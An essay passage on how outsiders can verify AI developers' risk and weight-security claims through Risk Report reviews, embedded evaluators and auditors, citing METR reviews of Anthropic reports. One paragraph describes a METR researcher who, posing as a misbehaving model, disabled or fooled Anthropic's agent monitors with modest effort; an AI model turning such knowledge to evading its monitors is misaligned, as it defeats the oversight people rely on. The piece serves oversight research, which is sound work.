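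### External review of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Reviewers with confidential access could settle some questions that the indexes can't. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires the company to obtain an outside review if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the report's redactions prevent readers from judging the overall risk. Otherwise, Anthropic has to obtain one only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks.

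According to thezvi, the trust did not ask for a review of the August report, and it should ask for one next time at the latest. Anthropic did have its own model review the report, giving a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Such a review may find contradictions between the report and the company's records, but outsiders can't treat a reviewer that Anthropic trained and instructed as independent.

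The duty to obtain a review may soon apply, because Anthropic now says it has reached the threshold for automated research. But Anthropic based that judgment on models it expects to build, so it could argue that its next Risk Report covers no model that requires a review. An observer should check how that report classifies the models it covers.

When a review takes place, the reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions. They could report whether the six hidden caveats are trivial or serious without revealing them, but they would judge a document without testing the defences. Anthropic also selects reviewers for their experience in testing models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, which is a different skill from securing a data centre. It may divide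 a report among specialists and could give the part on weights to a security expert, but the policy doesn't require this.

The reviews so far have dealt with other risks. Anthropic (2025) included a review by METR in a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its next review covered one section of the February Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) accepts that conclusion but finds the report's evidence inadequate.

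Anthropic's argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and the lowest probability they could choose for the key question was "<50%". Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR (2026) found that one employee had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. A reader of the public report could not have discovered this. Outside observers would be equally unable to detect a similar mistake about security against theft, such as counting a cloud partner that hadn't replied as one that met the standard.

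METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because it had other evidence. It had tested the model itself, and months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating research. A reviewer of weight security would lack such outside evidence, because a successful theft may never become public, so the company's internal evidence would have to be much stronger. METR also notes that it lacks expertise in cybersecurity, so although it has the most experience reviewing Anthropic's reports, it isn't the obvious choice to review weight security.

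Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it did not, and it redacted nothing. It let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if it was never published. In future, METR wants the company to be able to redact a review but not block it. The review took about nine weeks from its official start to publication, more than twice the 30 days now specified in Anthropic's policy.

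Anthropic also promises to commission an outside check about once a year of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. Such a check could confirm who approved a decision and when, which would help answer the observer's second and third questions. By design, it doesn't examine whether the results were good.

### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators work inside the company, so they can examine systems as well as documents. Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to use them and says it has begun working with some. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the pledge. Whether these evaluators can report on security against theft depends on whether any of them specialises in security, which systems they may examine and what they may publish.

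An earlier visit suggests what outside observers could find. METR (2026) sent a researcher to work inside Anthropic for several weeks and test the software that monitors its AI agents. Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and concluded that current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did. METR could not have established these findings from a description of the software.

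A security specialist could test how well a developer protects its model weights by requesting access without a good reason and seeing whether a colleague approves it, or by searching the network for copies that are missing from the company's records. They could also count the exceptions to each control.

Random checks of a developer's records find common failures more easily than rare ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of approvals for access to the weights lack a valid reason. An evaluator who examines 50 approvals at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one bad one. If only 0.5% are bad, the chance is 22%. An evaluator is therefore likely to notice widespread carelessness but could easily miss a single administrator recruited by a foreign state.

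Evaluators also add to the risk of theft, because a state could recruit one of them. The company can limit this risk by letting them inspect access records and settings without giving them access to the weights. Evaluators find it harder to stay independent when they share an office with the people they assess and need the company's permission to return. A fixed term and a right to publish without the company's approval would help.

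### Auditors who publish only a conclusion

An auditor could examine the defences in confidence and publish only whether they meet the standard. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, though only against each company's own framework. To be useful, the auditor's short public statement has to specify the version of the standard, the systems and attackers covered, the dates of the work, who paid for it and whether the company withheld anything.

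METR tried one element of this format in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk that AI agents would operate out of control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR declared that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. An auditor of weight security could likewise tell readers whether the redacted material would change the auditor's conclusions.

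An auditor could also check a modelled probability of theft. No auditor can measure the true probability, but they can find out whether the developer left out an attacker, whether it settled on its inputs before it knew the result, and how easily the result changes. In the invented example used throughout, the better-protected developer has a modelled 8.1% yearly chance of theft, below its limit of 10%. If the chance that the state attempts a theft is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the figure is 12.6% and the developer has to stop. An honest auditor would report that the developer passes on its own assumptions but fails on others that are just as reasonable, since reporting only a pass would hide the failure.

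A developer could hire three auditors and publish only the most favourable result. To prevent this, it should have to announce each appointment before the work begins, so that outsiders can tell when a verdict is missing. Someone other than the developer should also choose the auditor, or at least approve the choice, as Anthropic's trust does for its reviewers.

A negative verdict is harder to publish, because thieves could learn from it that the weights are poorly guarded. The auditor could tell the board and a regulator immediately and the public after a fixed delay, such as 90 days, so that the developer has time to take the weights offline or fix the weakness. But a developer that keeps to its condition has to stop training or releasing the model immediately, and outsiders may guess why before the delay ends.
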